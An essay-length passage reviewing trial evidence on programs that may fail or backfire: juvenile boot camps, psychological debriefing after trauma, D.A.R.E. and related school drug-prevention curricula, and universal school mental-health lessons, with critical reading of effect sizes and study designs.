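Boot camps try to reform offenders by treating them like army recruits. Georgia and Oklahoma opened the first ones for adults in 1983, and camps for juveniles followed. *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell, 2005) describes the usual routine. Inmates get up early, march and exercise, and those who misbehave must immediately do push-ups as punishment. They wear uniforms and address the staff by military titles, and families often attend a graduation ceremony. Juvenile camps rely less on hard labour than adult camps and must by law provide schooling.

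Boot camps were also expected to save money. Meade and Steiner's *The total effects of boot camps that house juveniles* (2010) explains that a camp could replace a longer stay in an ordinary institution, and would save more if its graduates committed fewer crimes. The number of juvenile camps in the United States rose from 15 in 1994 to 53 in 1999, according to Youth Today's *Boot Camps Get Dismissed* (2006).

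Controls in the prison-visit trials got no program, but controls in the boot camp studies were on probation or in some other institution. A null result for a boot camp therefore means that it did about as well as the usual sentence, which may itself do harm.

Wilson and colleagues collected 32 studies with 43 comparisons, nearly all from the United States. The average odds ratio was 0.98, or almost no difference. This figure inverts their published ratio to match the others given here, so a value below 1 favours the camps. The results varied more than chance would explain, with some camps doing better than the alternative and others worse.

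Only four of these studies used random assignment, so some of the variation in results may come from differences between the offenders. Three of the four left out people who dropped out of the camp, which should make the camps look better, because people who finish are probably less likely to reoffend. Even so, the randomized studies found slightly worse results for the camps than the other studies did, so the studies' flaws are unlikely to be hiding a benefit.

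### Cleveland, Denver and Mobile

In 1992 the Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention, part of the US Department of Justice, funded three camps and an experiment to test them. The office's *Boot Camps for Juvenile Offenders* (1997) summarises the results. Boys spent about three months in a camp and then several more months in a program of schooling and supervision at home. The evaluators counted new offences that a juvenile court had confirmed.

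| Camp | Main emphasis | Camp group who reoffended | Controls who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Drill at first, then learning and skills | 72% | 50% |
| Denver | Strict discipline and physical training | 39% | 36% |
| Mobile | Roughly equal drill and teaching | 28% | 31% |

Only the Cleveland difference was significant, and it favoured the controls, who had been in ordinary state or county institutions. The 72 percent covers only boys who completed the camp, but 93 percent of the boys did. Even if all the others had stayed out of trouble, the figure would have been about 67 percent.

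The raw gap of 22 points may exaggerate the harm, because the camp boys were free sooner. They spent 90 days in confinement and the controls more than 220, so the camp boys probably had several more months in which to reoffend before the evaluators stopped counting. The evaluators used a statistical method that allowed for this, and the difference remained significant.

The Denver result is harder to interpret because the reported rate is for boys released from the camp. Only 65 percent of the boys assigned to the camp graduated, partly because officials disqualified some before they arrived. If the rate leaves out many of those who did not finish, the comparison makes the camp look better than it was.

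In 1995, before the results were known, the Cleveland camp's operator, Yitzak Bakal, told Youth Today that "kids like this structure" and that they spoke of being productive for the first time in their lives. Within three months, 68 percent of graduates had improved by at least one grade level in reading. But the boys did worse than the controls after they left, even though Bakal may have been right about how they felt and the reading gains may have been real.

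The camps' costs show why the choice of comparison matters. In Cleveland, a camp place with aftercare cost about $14,000 per boy, compared with $25,500 to $28,000 for the alternative institutions, so a camp with the same reoffending rate would have saved money. In Denver, the camp cost about nine times as much as probation. Judges may be tempted to send boys to a camp who would otherwise have stayed at home, and OJJDP cites research in which offenders at low or moderate risk did worse under intensive supervision than on ordinary probation. Wilson and colleagues also found poor results in the three studies that compared camps with probation, although three studies are too few to be strong evidence.

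### A longer trial in California

*Examining the Effectiveness of Boot Camps* (Bottcher and Ezell, 2005) reports a larger experiment with a much longer follow-up. The California Youth Authority, which ran the state's institutions for young offenders, had a program called LEAD that combined a boot camp with intensive supervision after release. Arrest records over about seven and a half years showed no significant difference between 348 participants and 284 controls in how soon or how often they were arrested again.

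This is better evidence than most null results because a trial of this size would almost certainly detect a difference in the share arrested as large as Cleveland's, though it could miss one of a few percentage points. LEAD therefore probably had little effect on arrests compared with the usual institutions. But arrest rates don't capture deaths or serious injuries during training, and Bottcher and Ezell note that well-publicised tragedies had also raised doubts about juvenile camps.

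### Does treatment make the difference?

Some boot camps spend much of the day on counselling, drug treatment and schooling, while others spend it on drill, exercise and discipline. This probably matters because drill teaches a boy to obey an instructor who will not be there when he gets home, and it doesn't treat an addiction or make up for years of missed school. An army recruit who completes basic training goes on to a job with the same rules, but a young offender usually returns to the neighbourhood where he got into trouble.

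Comparisons between boot camps give weak evidence that those prioritising treatment do better. In Wilson and colleagues' review, these camps had an average odds ratio of 0.91 for reoffending, compared with 1.11 for the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Among juvenile camps, those without counselling did significantly worse, but there were only three of them, and the difference shrank when the reviewers adjusted for the studies' methods.

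The reviewers had little information for classifying the camps. If a report mentioned drug treatment, they counted the camp as providing it, whether it was an intensive course or occasional meetings of Narcotics Anonymous. Camps that offer counselling may also have better staff or take less difficult offenders. Nobody assigned camps to include or omit treatment, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing people who chose a program with people who did not.

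The three federal camps also fit the theory badly. Cleveland, where drill gave way to learning and skills, had the worst result, while Denver, the most military of the three, did about as well as its control group. But the camps differed in other ways, so this doesn't refute the theory. Cleveland took more boys who had committed violent offences, lost most of its original drill instructors within a year and had to move its aftercare program twice. None of the three delivered its aftercare as planned, so their results can't show what a well-run version would achieve.

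Even if camps with treatment do work better, the drill may not contribute to the improvement. Critics argue that shouting and humiliation undermine the trust that therapy depends on. If they are right, the same treatment would work better outside a boot camp. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign young offenders to a treatment program with military drill or to the same program without it.

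### New Zealand's military-style academies

Military discipline for young offenders still has appeal. In 2024, New Zealand began piloting military-style academies, with a residential stage followed by support in the community. Such a program is arguably different from the American boot camps of the 1990s, but adding aftercare is not enough to assume success, because LEAD also combined a camp with intensive support afterwards.

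A pilot without a control group can show whether staff can run the academy safely, what it costs, whether the young people stay, and whether they receive the promised schooling and treatment. In the three federal camps, the evaluators did not need the control groups to find serious failures of aftercare. A pilot can also reveal some harms directly, such as injuries during exercise or assaults by staff.

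Without a comparison group, an evaluation can't show whether the academy reduces offending, because nobody would know how many of the same youths would have reoffended after an ordinary sentence. Even a fall in the number of offences would not show that the academy worked, since some decline is likely anyway, as in the invented mentoring trial. The youths also have little opportunity to commit crimes in the community while living in a secure residence, so an evaluator who counts those months will find a drop in offending that any form of custody would have produced.

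Ten youths are also too few to measure a reoffending rate precisely. If seven of the ten reoffend, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. Adding ten randomly chosen controls would make the comparison fair but still not very informative. Even if all ten controls reoffended, the difference would be statistically significant only if no more than five of the academy youths did. A government that wanted to know whether its academies worked would need to assign places by lottery over many intakes and follow everyone who entered the lottery, including those who didn't get a place.

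## Does debriefing after a trauma prevent distress or prolong it?

Unlike prison visits and boot camps, which were meant to be unpleasant, psychological debriefing was meant to comfort people. A trained helper meets people within days of a frightening event, such as a crash or a robbery, and asks them to describe what happened and how they felt. The aim is to ease their distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive the event in nightmares or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it and remain constantly on edge.

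Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, described the best-known form of debriefing, critical incident stress debriefing, in 1983. He saw similarities between the stress of emergency work and combat (Stileman and Jones, *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, 2023). Armies already had a tradition of debriefing. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (Bisson, 2000) describes how the US Army's chief historian in the Second World War gathered soldiers on the battlefield to go over the fighting. He was collecting information but noticed that the talks also raised morale.

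A standard session lasts one to three hours and ideally takes place one to three days after the event. The leaders include a mental health professional and a trained colleague from the participants' line of work. They explain the purpose of the meeting and promise confidentiality. The participants then describe, in order, what happened, what first went through their minds, and what they felt, such as fear, guilt or anger. Next they discuss any symptoms they have noticed, such as poor sleep. The leaders explain that these reactions are normal, describe others that may follow and suggest ways of coping. They finish by answering questions and telling people where to get more help.

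### Why the idea appealed

Psychologists had long believed that talking about a trauma heals and that suppressing it does damage. If that is true, it makes sense to start talking before people get into the habit of avoiding the memory. Raphael, Meldrum and McFarlane (1995), in *Does debriefing after psychological trauma work?*, suggested that debriefing also met the needs of people who had not been hurt, by giving bystanders a way to deal with their helplessness and letting managers show concern.

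Employers also hoped debriefing would protect them from lawsuits. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) report in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* that it became compulsory for bank employees in Britain and Australia and in some British police forces.

Raphael and colleagues found no randomized trials of debriefing. In one study of 195 people who had helped after an earthquake, the 62 who attended a debriefing improved less over two years than the others, although most of the 62 called it helpful. Those who attended may have been more distressed to begin with, so Raphael and colleagues called for proper trials.

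### The burns trial

Jonathan Bisson had learned about debriefing as a trainee psychiatrist in the British Army and used it in his own practice. In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to a debriefing, alone or with a partner, or to no intervention. An interviewer who did not know which patients had been debriefed reassessed 110 of them after three and thirteen months. At thirteen months, 16 of the debriefed patients (26 percent) had PTSD, compared with four of the controls (9 percent).

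But the debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress at the start, and both predicted a worse outcome. The patients had filled in the first questionnaires before the random assignment, so the difference in distress was due to chance, not the debriefing.

How much of the result it explains is less clear. Rose and colleagues report that adjusting for initial distress did not change the result. But when Bisson also adjusted for burn size in his thesis, burn size and early depression predicted symptom severity, and debriefing did not significantly improve the prediction. With only about 100 patients, this analysis could have missed a modest effect. The trial is good evidence that debriefing did not help these patients much, if at all, but it doesn't show that debriefing nearly tripled their rate of PTSD.

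### The Oxford trial

*A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of road traffic accidents* (Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues, 1996) describes a trial of 106 patients at an Oxford hospital. The researchers randomly chose 54 to receive an hour's debriefing, usually within two days of the accident, and a leaflet that encouraged them to talk to family and friends. Four months later, the debriefed patients were no better than the controls on any measure and significantly worse on two parts of a general symptom questionnaire. However, the debriefed patients had been more severely injured, and the researchers had lost touch with 22 percent of them, compared with 6 percent of the controls.

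In *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed up 61 of the patients after three years. Overall, the debriefed and control groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, the Impact of Event Scale, which covers intrusive memories and attempts to avoid reminders. The researchers then looked separately at patients who had scored in roughly the top quarter just after the accident. Those who had been debriefed still had symptoms three years later, while the controls had recovered to about the level of everyone else. Debriefing made no difference among patients with low initial scores.

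This finding did much to damage debriefing's reputation, but it comes from about eight debriefed patients and nine controls. The debriefed patients had also been more badly injured. When the researchers adjusted for injuries, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

The debriefed patients also reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more money problems, and 20 percent of them described major chronic health problems, compared with 3 percent of the controls. It's hard to see how an hour's conversation could cause all this. Lasting distress can make pain feel worse, but the debriefed patients also had more serious injuries to their arms and legs. The difference in pain remained after adjustment for injury scores, though a simple score may not reflect how disabling a broken leg is.

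### Pooled results

Rose and colleagues found 15 randomized or nearly randomized trials of single-session debriefing, most of them of poor quality, and could pool only some of them. These are their odds ratios for a diagnosis of PTSD after debriefing:

| Time of assessment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 0.58 (0.10 to 3.26) |
| 3 to 6 months | 1.17 (0.70 to 1.98) |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.93 (0.35 to 2.46) |
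| 13 months (burns trial only) | 2.51 (1.24 to 5.09) |

The first three results are not statistically significant, and their confidence intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit or serious harm. The only significant result comes from the burns trial, in which random assignment happened to produce unbalanced groups.

Symptom scores give more precise results. Reviewers often express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that they can combine different questionnaires. Between six and thirteen months, debriefed people scored 0.26 standard deviations worse than the controls on PTSD symptoms (0.01 to 0.50) and 0.33 worse on depression (0.09 to 0.58). These differences are small, and the same imbalance probably affects them, because the burns trial's last interviews fall within this period.

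Rose and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of benefit and that compulsory debriefing should stop. Clinical guidelines later adopted this view. The recommendation was reasonable even without proof of harm, because an employer should have evidence that a treatment works before forcing it on people.

*Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (van Emmerik, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2002) measured how much people in seven studies improved over time. PTSD symptoms fell by 0.47 standard deviations without any intervention (0.28 to 0.66), by 0.65 with other kinds of session (0.14 to 1.16), and by only 0.13 with Mitchell's kind of debriefing (−0.29 to 0.55). The researchers concluded only that debriefing does not improve on natural recovery. The figures suggest that it may have slowed recovery, but if those for debriefing and no intervention are independent, a gap that large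 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

### Did the trials test the wrong thing?

Mitchell and George Everly, who wrote the manual for the method, objected that these trials tested single sessions for individual patients. They had intended debriefing for groups of emergency workers, as part of a wider support program. A fire crew is used to working together and has trained for terrible scenes, whereas a burns patient is alone, in pain and unprepared. Mayou and colleagues acknowledged that their session was shorter and less structured than Mitchell's, and Rose and colleagues said they could not judge group debriefing.

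The objection is partly right, but Bisson notes that Mitchell's 1983 article presented the method as suitable for individuals or groups, and many practitioners did use it as a single session on its own. The trials therefore tested a form of debriefing that patients were receiving in practice.

Defenders also argue that the sessions came too soon, but in one Australian trial, victims of workplace robberies had far fewer symptoms when debriefed within ten hours than when debriefed after two days. The trial had no group without debriefing, so it can't show whether debriefing helped at either time.

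Stileman and Jones collected studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work, which is much closer to the use Mitchell intended. Five of the studies were randomized trials. The intervals below come from their standard errors, and negative numbers indicate better outcomes with debriefing.

| Participants | Number analysed | Difference in PTSD symptoms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| American peacekeepers, 2008 | 382 | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.10) |
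| American soldiers back from Iraq, 2009 | 514 | −0.21 (−0.39 to −0.03) |
| Military personnel, 2012 | 832 | −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.11) |
| Volunteer firefighters, 2014 | 39 | 0.15 (−0.48 to 0.78) |
| Researchers on violence in Uganda, 2017 | 52 | 0.62 (0.07 to 1.17) |

Amy Adler and colleagues ran both American trials. In the first, they assigned groups of peacekeepers to Mitchell's debriefing, a stress management class or nothing. Trained professionals led the debriefings, and the researchers taped the sessions to check that the leaders followed the method. Debriefing had no significant effect overall.

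The review *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* lists small benefits in both trials for soldiers under high stress. The evidence for the peacekeepers is weaker than this suggests. According to another review, *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams*, the most exposed soldiers did better with debriefing than with the stress class, but those who got neither also did better than those in the class. The class may have been unhelpful, and debriefing merely harmless. The sessions also took place at the end of a deployment, not within days of a particular event.

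The 2009 trial tested a different version, called Battlemind debriefing. The figure in the table covers only the soldiers who had seen the most combat. This result suggests that some form of group session may help such soldiers slightly, but it isn't evidence for Mitchell's method.

Michelle Tuckey and Jill Scott's firefighter trial is the closest to the original idea of debriefing. They randomly assigned fire brigades that had been through a traumatic event together to a 90-minute debriefing in Mitchell's seven stages, a stress management class, or screening alone. Debriefing had no significant effect on PTSD symptoms, although debriefed firefighters reported drinking less and having a better quality of life. With only 67 participants in three groups, the trial could have missed all but a very large effect on PTSD, and the improvements in drinking and quality of life need to be replicated.

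Across the five trials, the average difference was −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.10). When Stileman and Jones added non-randomized studies and kept only those with a single session, they found a small but significant benefit of −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.02). From this, they suggest that earlier reviewers may have dismissed debriefing too soon.

That reads too much into one of several subgroup analyses. In some of the non-randomized studies, the controls had turned debriefing down or came from a different occupation. Pooling the table's figures for only the four randomized trials of single sessions gives −0.09, with an interval from −0.19 to almost exactly zero. That interval may be too narrow, because people who serve in the same platoon tend to have similar outcomes. Group debriefing at work therefore probably does little harm on average, but nobody has shown that it prevents PTSD. Defenders are right that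 the findings from hospital patients don't automatically apply to fire crews, but they still lack the evidence they would need to recommend group debriefing.

### Why might talking make things worse?

The usual explanation starts from the fact that many people recover without help. Bisson describes a study in which 65 percent of assault victims had the symptoms of PTSD after one week and only 12 percent after six months. Rape victims recovered more slowly; 94 percent had the symptoms at first and 42 percent after six months. Many people in both groups had dropped out by then, so the six-month percentages are rough.

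Natural recovery leaves debriefing less to improve and inflates its apparent benefit in studies without a control group. Symptoms fell by an average of 1.78 standard deviations after debriefing in the uncontrolled studies that Stileman and Jones collected, but the benefit over controls was close to zero in the randomized trials.

Debriefing could do harm by disturbing this recovery. Describing a trauma in detail arouses strong fear. Therapists who treat established PTSD also ask patients to describe the trauma, but they repeat the exercise until the fear subsides. Rose and colleagues suggest that a single session may end while the person is still frightened and so traumatize them again.

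Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tested the emotional and educational parts of debriefing separately. They randomly assigned 236 survivors of assaults and accidents in Amsterdam to one of three groups. One group went over their emotions in detail, another learned about symptoms, and the third had no debriefing. All three groups improved, with no significant difference between them. But among people who were already highly aroused, with problems such as poor sleep or jumpiness, those who had the emotional session had worse PTSD symptoms six weeks later than similar people who had no debriefing.

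This is the best evidence that retelling can do harm, but it isn't very strong. Only 59 people, spread over the three groups, were highly aroused, and the difference was no longer significant at six months. The researchers found no harm from debriefing among people with many intrusive memories or among those with much avoidance, the symptoms that marked out the vulnerable patients in Oxford. Both trials suggest that debriefing may harm some people who are very distressed at the start, but the results differ on which kind of distress matters.

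Another possibility is that debriefing teaches people to expect symptoms. Someone who hears that nightmares are common after a crash may start to watch for them or come to see ordinary distress as an illness. The Amsterdam trial gives this idea little support, because people who only learned about symptoms did about as well as the controls. The results of the peacekeepers' stress class fit it better, since the most exposed soldiers did worse after the class than with no intervention.

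The Ugandan trial is harder to interpret. The participants were researchers who had interviewed children about violence, and they had shown no unusual distress beforehand. Those who attended group debriefings reported more symptoms afterward than the controls did. The sessions may have upset them, or may have made them better at noticing and naming feelings that the controls had too. Using interviewers who don't know who was debriefed can't settle this alone, because they still rely on what people tell them, so a trial would also need a measure that doesn't depend on self-report, such as sick leave.

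## What did D.A.R.E. and other prevention lessons in schools do?

Prevention lessons in schools go to the whole class, including the many pupils who would never have had the problem the lessons are meant to prevent. The best-known example is Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., which the Los Angeles police and school district created in 1983. Uniformed police officers taught 17 weekly lessons to pupils in their last year of elementary school, mostly aged 10 to 12. By 1996, about 70 percent of American school districts used the program.

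*Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education* (Rosenbaum and Hanson, 1998) explains the theory behind the lessons, which resembles vaccination. Pupils practise refusing drugs in role plays, which give them a weak dose of the pressure they will meet later. They also learn to recognise how advertisements make beer and cigarettes attractive. Other lessons aim to raise self-esteem and teach pupils to manage stress and make decisions, on the assumption that confident children are less likely to accept drugs from friends.

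Many early evaluations surveyed pupils only after the lessons, and some had no control group. Rosenbaum and Hanson found that better-designed studies reported smaller effects on drug use.

### A solid null result

*A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) pooled the eight evaluations that met its standards for rigor. On average, D.A.R.E. reduced drug use by 0.06 standard deviations. If 20 percent of pupils would otherwise have used a drug, an effect of that size would lower that to about 18 percent. Programs in which pupils spent more time discussing and practising did better than D.A.R.E.

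These results were short-term, but a fair test has to follow pupils for years because few 12-year-olds use drugs, with or without D.A.R.E. In Rosenbaum and Hanson's study, 2.5 percent of pupils had used marijuana in the past month shortly before high school, compared with about 25 percent at the end of high school.

A research group in Kentucky followed pupils from 23 elementary schools randomly chosen to receive D.A.R.E. and eight comparison schools. *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (project DARE)* (Clayton, Cattarello and Johnstone, 1996) reported on five years of follow-up, and *Project DARE* (Lynam, Milich and colleagues, 1999) surveyed 1,002 of the participants at age 20. The two groups differed little in drug use, attitudes to drugs or self-esteem, and the D.A.R.E. group did not do better on any measure.

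The comparison pupils had received ordinary drug education, so this result means that D.A.R.E. did no better than the usual lessons. Pupils from the same school also tend to behave alike, so assigning 31 schools gave a less precise result than assigning the 1,002 participants individually would have.

*Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) pooled the evaluations published in scientific journals and found an average benefit of 0.023 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08. On that interval, if 20 percent of pupils would have used drugs without the program, between about 18 and 21 percent would do so with it. This is much better evidence of no effect than a null result from one small trial. Journals tend to favour positive results, which would, if anything, have made D.A.R.E. look better than it was.

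Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, reached much the same conclusion from 20 studies. They also found that the effects on drug use varied between studies no more than chance would explain. The average is therefore less likely to hide large benefits in some places and large harms in others, although this finding gives little information about differences between pupils within a study.

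### Did drug use rise in the suburbs?

D.A.R.E. nevertheless has a reputation for increasing drug use. Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a lesson increases the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Much of the evidence comes from Rosenbaum and Hanson's study in Illinois, which followed 1,798 pupils from 36 elementary schools for more than six years.

The researchers matched the schools into 18 pairs. In the 12 urban and suburban pairs, they randomly chose which school would get D.A.R.E. in the spring of 1990. In the six rural pairs, they had to use schools where D.A.R.E. officers already worked and find similar schools in nearby counties to compare them with.

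At first, pupils who had taken the lessons thought worse of drugs, had higher self-esteem and smoked less than the controls. After three years, the only remaining gain in attitudes and skills was greater confidence in resisting friends, and after four years that had gone too. In the fourth year, D.A.R.E. pupils reported having first got drunk at a later age than the controls, but in the fifth they reported more drinking and drug use. Rosenbaum and Hanson analysed all the years together and found no significant effect on any of their four main measures of drug use.

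They then looked at each kind of area separately. The table shows how much higher or lower the D.A.R.E. pupils scored than the controls. Positive numbers mean the D.A.R.E. pupils reported more use.

| Measure | Urban | Rural | Suburban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, past 30 days | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Alcohol, lifetime | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Alcohol and other drugs, past 30 days | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
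| Alcohol and other drugs, lifetime | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.28 |

Only the suburban differences were significant. Rosenbaum and Hanson put the increase in drug use there at 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the drug. The four results aren't independent, because the broader measures include alcohol and anyone who drank last month has also drunk in their lifetime.

When the researchers adjusted for other drug education that pupils received later, only the difference in lifetime use of alcohol and other drugs remained significant at the usual level. Critics of the boomerang claim can overstate this result, because the extra lessons came after random assignment, and adjusting for something that happens later can introduce bias. The adjusted analysis also had to leave out the first survey after the program.

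A better reason for doubt is that the analysis ignored similarities among pupils from the same elementary school. Rosenbaum and Hanson thought this acceptable because the correlations within schools were small, mostly well below 0.05. But with about 50 pupils per school at the start, a correlation of just 0.02 would make the true standard error about 40 percent larger than the calculated one. Chance would then produce a result that barely reached significance about one time in six.

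Rosenbaum and Hanson said that another study, not yet published, had found the same pattern in different pupils, and they urged other researchers to take it seriously. They had no firm explanation, but their observers noticed that officers in urban schools spent more time with pupils outside class, while suburban officers tended to leave for the next school. Suburban pupils were also usually a year older when they took the course. Either difference might explain why the lessons worked less well in the suburbs, but not why they would make pupils use more drugs.

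The Illinois study also found that pupils who received more hours of drug education other than D.A.R.E. used more drugs and viewed them more favorably. This result is even harder to interpret, because the study did not assign these lessons at random and schools with a drug problem have good reason to schedule more of them.

The average null result for D.A.R.E. is therefore solid, while the increase in the suburbs is a possibility that this study can't establish.

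### Take Charge of Your Life

The evidence of harm is stronger for Take Charge of Your Life, a curriculum meant to improve on D.A.R.E. It taught older pupils, with ten lessons in seventh grade and seven more in ninth. D.A.R.E. officers led the lessons, but used more discussion, problem-solving and realistic role play than in the original program. They also used national survey data to correct the belief that everybody takes drugs.

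In *The Adolescent Substance Abuse Prevention Study*, Sloboda, Stephens and colleagues (2009) tested the program in six metropolitan areas, including Detroit, Houston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned 83 groups of schools, each a high school and its feeder middle schools, to the program or a control group, and analysed data from 17,320 pupils. By eleventh grade, pupils in the program schools reported significantly more drinking and smoking than the controls. Marijuana use did not differ between the two groups.

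This boomerang effect appeared in the sample as a whole, not just in a subgroup, and the analysis accounted for similarities between pupils in the same school. CrimeSolutions' *Taking Charge of Your Life*, a profile in the US Justice Department's register of program evaluations, reports that pupils in the program were also more likely to get drunk and to binge drink.

The trial's uneven pupil numbers are worrying. There were 10,028 pupils in 41 groups of program schools, about 245 per group, and 7,292 in 42 groups of control schools, about 174 per group. The control schools may just have been smaller. But pupils needed their parents' active consent to take part, and if parents in the program schools gave it more readily, the families in the program and control schools may have differed. The pupils had similar backgrounds and drug use at the start, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out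 unmeasured differences.

The increase occurred among pupils who had not used alcohol or tobacco when the study began, and mostly among white pupils. Those who already used marijuana seemed to benefit. For the initial non-users of alcohol and tobacco, CrimeSolutions reports more drinking in the past month but no significant difference over the past year. If both results are right, the lessons led some pupils who would have drunk during the year anyway to drink more often, but did not persuade abstainers to start.

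Sloboda and colleagues concluded that schools should not give the course to every pupil. That was sensible even though nobody had repeated the trial, because it was large and found harm on several outcomes.

### keepin' it REAL

D.A.R.E. America, the organisation behind the program, then adopted a curriculum called keepin' it REAL, which was originally designed for teachers to use with seventh graders in Arizona. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program and its effect among adolescents* (Gusmoes, Garcia-Cerde and colleagues, 2022) summarises the earlier trials. The seventh-grade version had favourable results in the United States, Mexico, Guatemala and Spain. The only randomized trial of a fifth-grade version found that drug use increased over three years compared with the controls, and the developers advised schools to use the program only in seventh grade.

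D.A.R.E. America worked with the developers on a new version for police officers to teach to fifth graders. It could not simply rely on the evidence from the Arizona classrooms, because it had changed both the age of the pupils and who taught them.

Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, evaluated this version under a contract with D.A.R.E. America. They surveyed 6,122 fifth graders in nine states, but the pandemic closed schools and only 24 percent completed a usable survey a year later. At that point, 1.8 percent of the D.A.R.E. pupils had drunk alcohol in the past month, compared with 9.7 percent of the controls.

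Hansen and colleagues compared each pupil with a simulated "virtual control" of the same age and with similar attitudes. Their algorithm used 25 earlier studies to estimate how attitudes change as children grow older, then calculated how likely such a child would be to drink. The real pupils drank about as much at the end as at the beginning, so nearly all of the reported benefit comes from the predicted rise in drinking among the virtual controls.

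That prediction is not credible. The virtual controls already drank significantly more than the real pupils before the lessons began, when the two should have matched. The formula also makes drinking rise far too quickly with age. In Hansen and colleagues' example, a girl's virtual control has a 1.2 percent chance of drinking in a given month at ten and a half, and a 4.6 percent chance ten months later. For a girl whose attitudes never change, the same formula gives about 50 percent by thirteen and a half. The researchers had estimated the effect of age from fifth graders alone, who are nearly all the same age. Their study therefore provides almost no evidence that the lessons prevented drinking.

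A much better test comes from Brazil, where military police teach a direct translation of the D.A.R.E. version in every state. Sanchez, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers in Brazil*, ran two randomized trials in 30 schools in São Paulo, with 1,727 fifth graders and 2,303 seventh graders. Nine months after the first survey, they found no evidence that the program prevented drug use in either grade.

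The researchers did find that seventh graders who already binge drank were more likely to continue if they had taken the course. This is weak evidence of harm, because only 132 of the seventh graders had reported binge drinking at the start, some of them missed the second survey, and the researchers made similar comparisons for several drugs and patterns of use.

There is no evidence here that better teaching would have produced a benefit, though supporters of a program often blame poor teaching when a trial finds none. Gusmoes and colleagues checked this by asking the officers to record which activities they had completed after each lesson. Pupils whose classes had received at least 80 percent of the program as planned did no better. In seventh grade, 10.9 percent of them had recently binge drunk, compared with 7.0 percent of the controls, although the researchers found no significant effect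 after adjusting for differences between the pupils. The officers were reporting on their own lessons, so their records may not be accurate. Gusmoes and colleagues still think the program might work if it were adapted to Brazil, but the adapted version would need its own trial.

### Mental-health lessons for every pupil

Schools also give lessons to prevent anxiety and depression. Teaching everyone avoids singling out troubled pupils and reaches those whose difficulties nobody has noticed. But it also gives a treatment, or something close to one, to many children who are well.

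The British MYRIAD trial, which Willem Kuyken, Susan Ball and colleagues reported in 2022, tested lessons in mindfulness, the practice of paying attention to one's present thoughts and sensations without judging them. Teachers in the program schools gave ten lessons to pupils in their first years of secondary school, while the other schools continued their usual social and emotional teaching. The analysis covered 8,376 pupils in 84 schools. A year later, the two groups' scores for risk of depression differed by 0.005 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. As with D.A.R.E., an interval this narrow is good evidence that the lessons made no difference on average.

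Jesus Montero-Marin and colleagues from the same project examined pupils already at risk of mental health problems. Those who had taken the mindfulness lessons ended up with slightly worse scores for depression and well-being than similar pupils in the control schools. The differences were too small to matter much to any one child, but they are a reason not to give the course to everybody, because at-risk pupils most need help.

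In Australia, Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) evaluated WISE Teens with more than 1,000 pupils in their early teens. The eight-week course was based on dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to control intense emotions. Immediately afterwards, pupils who had taken the course reported more depression and anxiety, and worse relationships with their parents, than pupils in ordinary lessons. Most of these differences faded, but relationships with parents remained worse for months.

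This result is more direct evidence of harm than the MYRIAD result because it concerns all the pupils who took the course, not only those at risk. But it comes from one trial that relied on pupils' own reports, and most of the effects were temporary. It shows that a treatment that works for patients can fail with a class of 13-year-olds, most of whom don't need it.

England's Education for Wellbeing trials, which reported in 2025, were much larger, with more than 30,000 pupils. They tested five approaches, including brief mindfulness and relaxation exercises and courses about mental health. Some lessons improved pupils' knowledge or their willingness to seek help. The trials did not find a general reduction in emotional difficulties, and some comparisons suggested harm, including among pupils who already had such difficulties. With five approaches, several outcomes and many groups of pupils,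 a few bad results would turn up by chance, so the lack of a general benefit is more reliable than any single finding of harm.

### Do the lessons turn distress into disorder?

In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed an explanation called the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They accept that talking about mental health helps some people recognise a disorder and get treatment, but they suspect that it leads others to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder. A pupil who feels nervous before a presentation may decide that she has anxiety, start avoiding presentations, and so never learn that she can cope with them. Her nervousness then gets worse and begins to resemble an anxiety disorder. As more people report problems, schools and governments respond with more awareness campaigns, which could start the process again.

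The hypothesis fits some of the trial results. It would explain why lessons meant to relieve symptoms sometimes increase them, as in WISE Teens. It could also explain why pupils with raised symptoms did worse in MYRIAD and in the British program that Guzman-Holst and colleagues describe, since these pupils have more unpleasant feelings to reinterpret.

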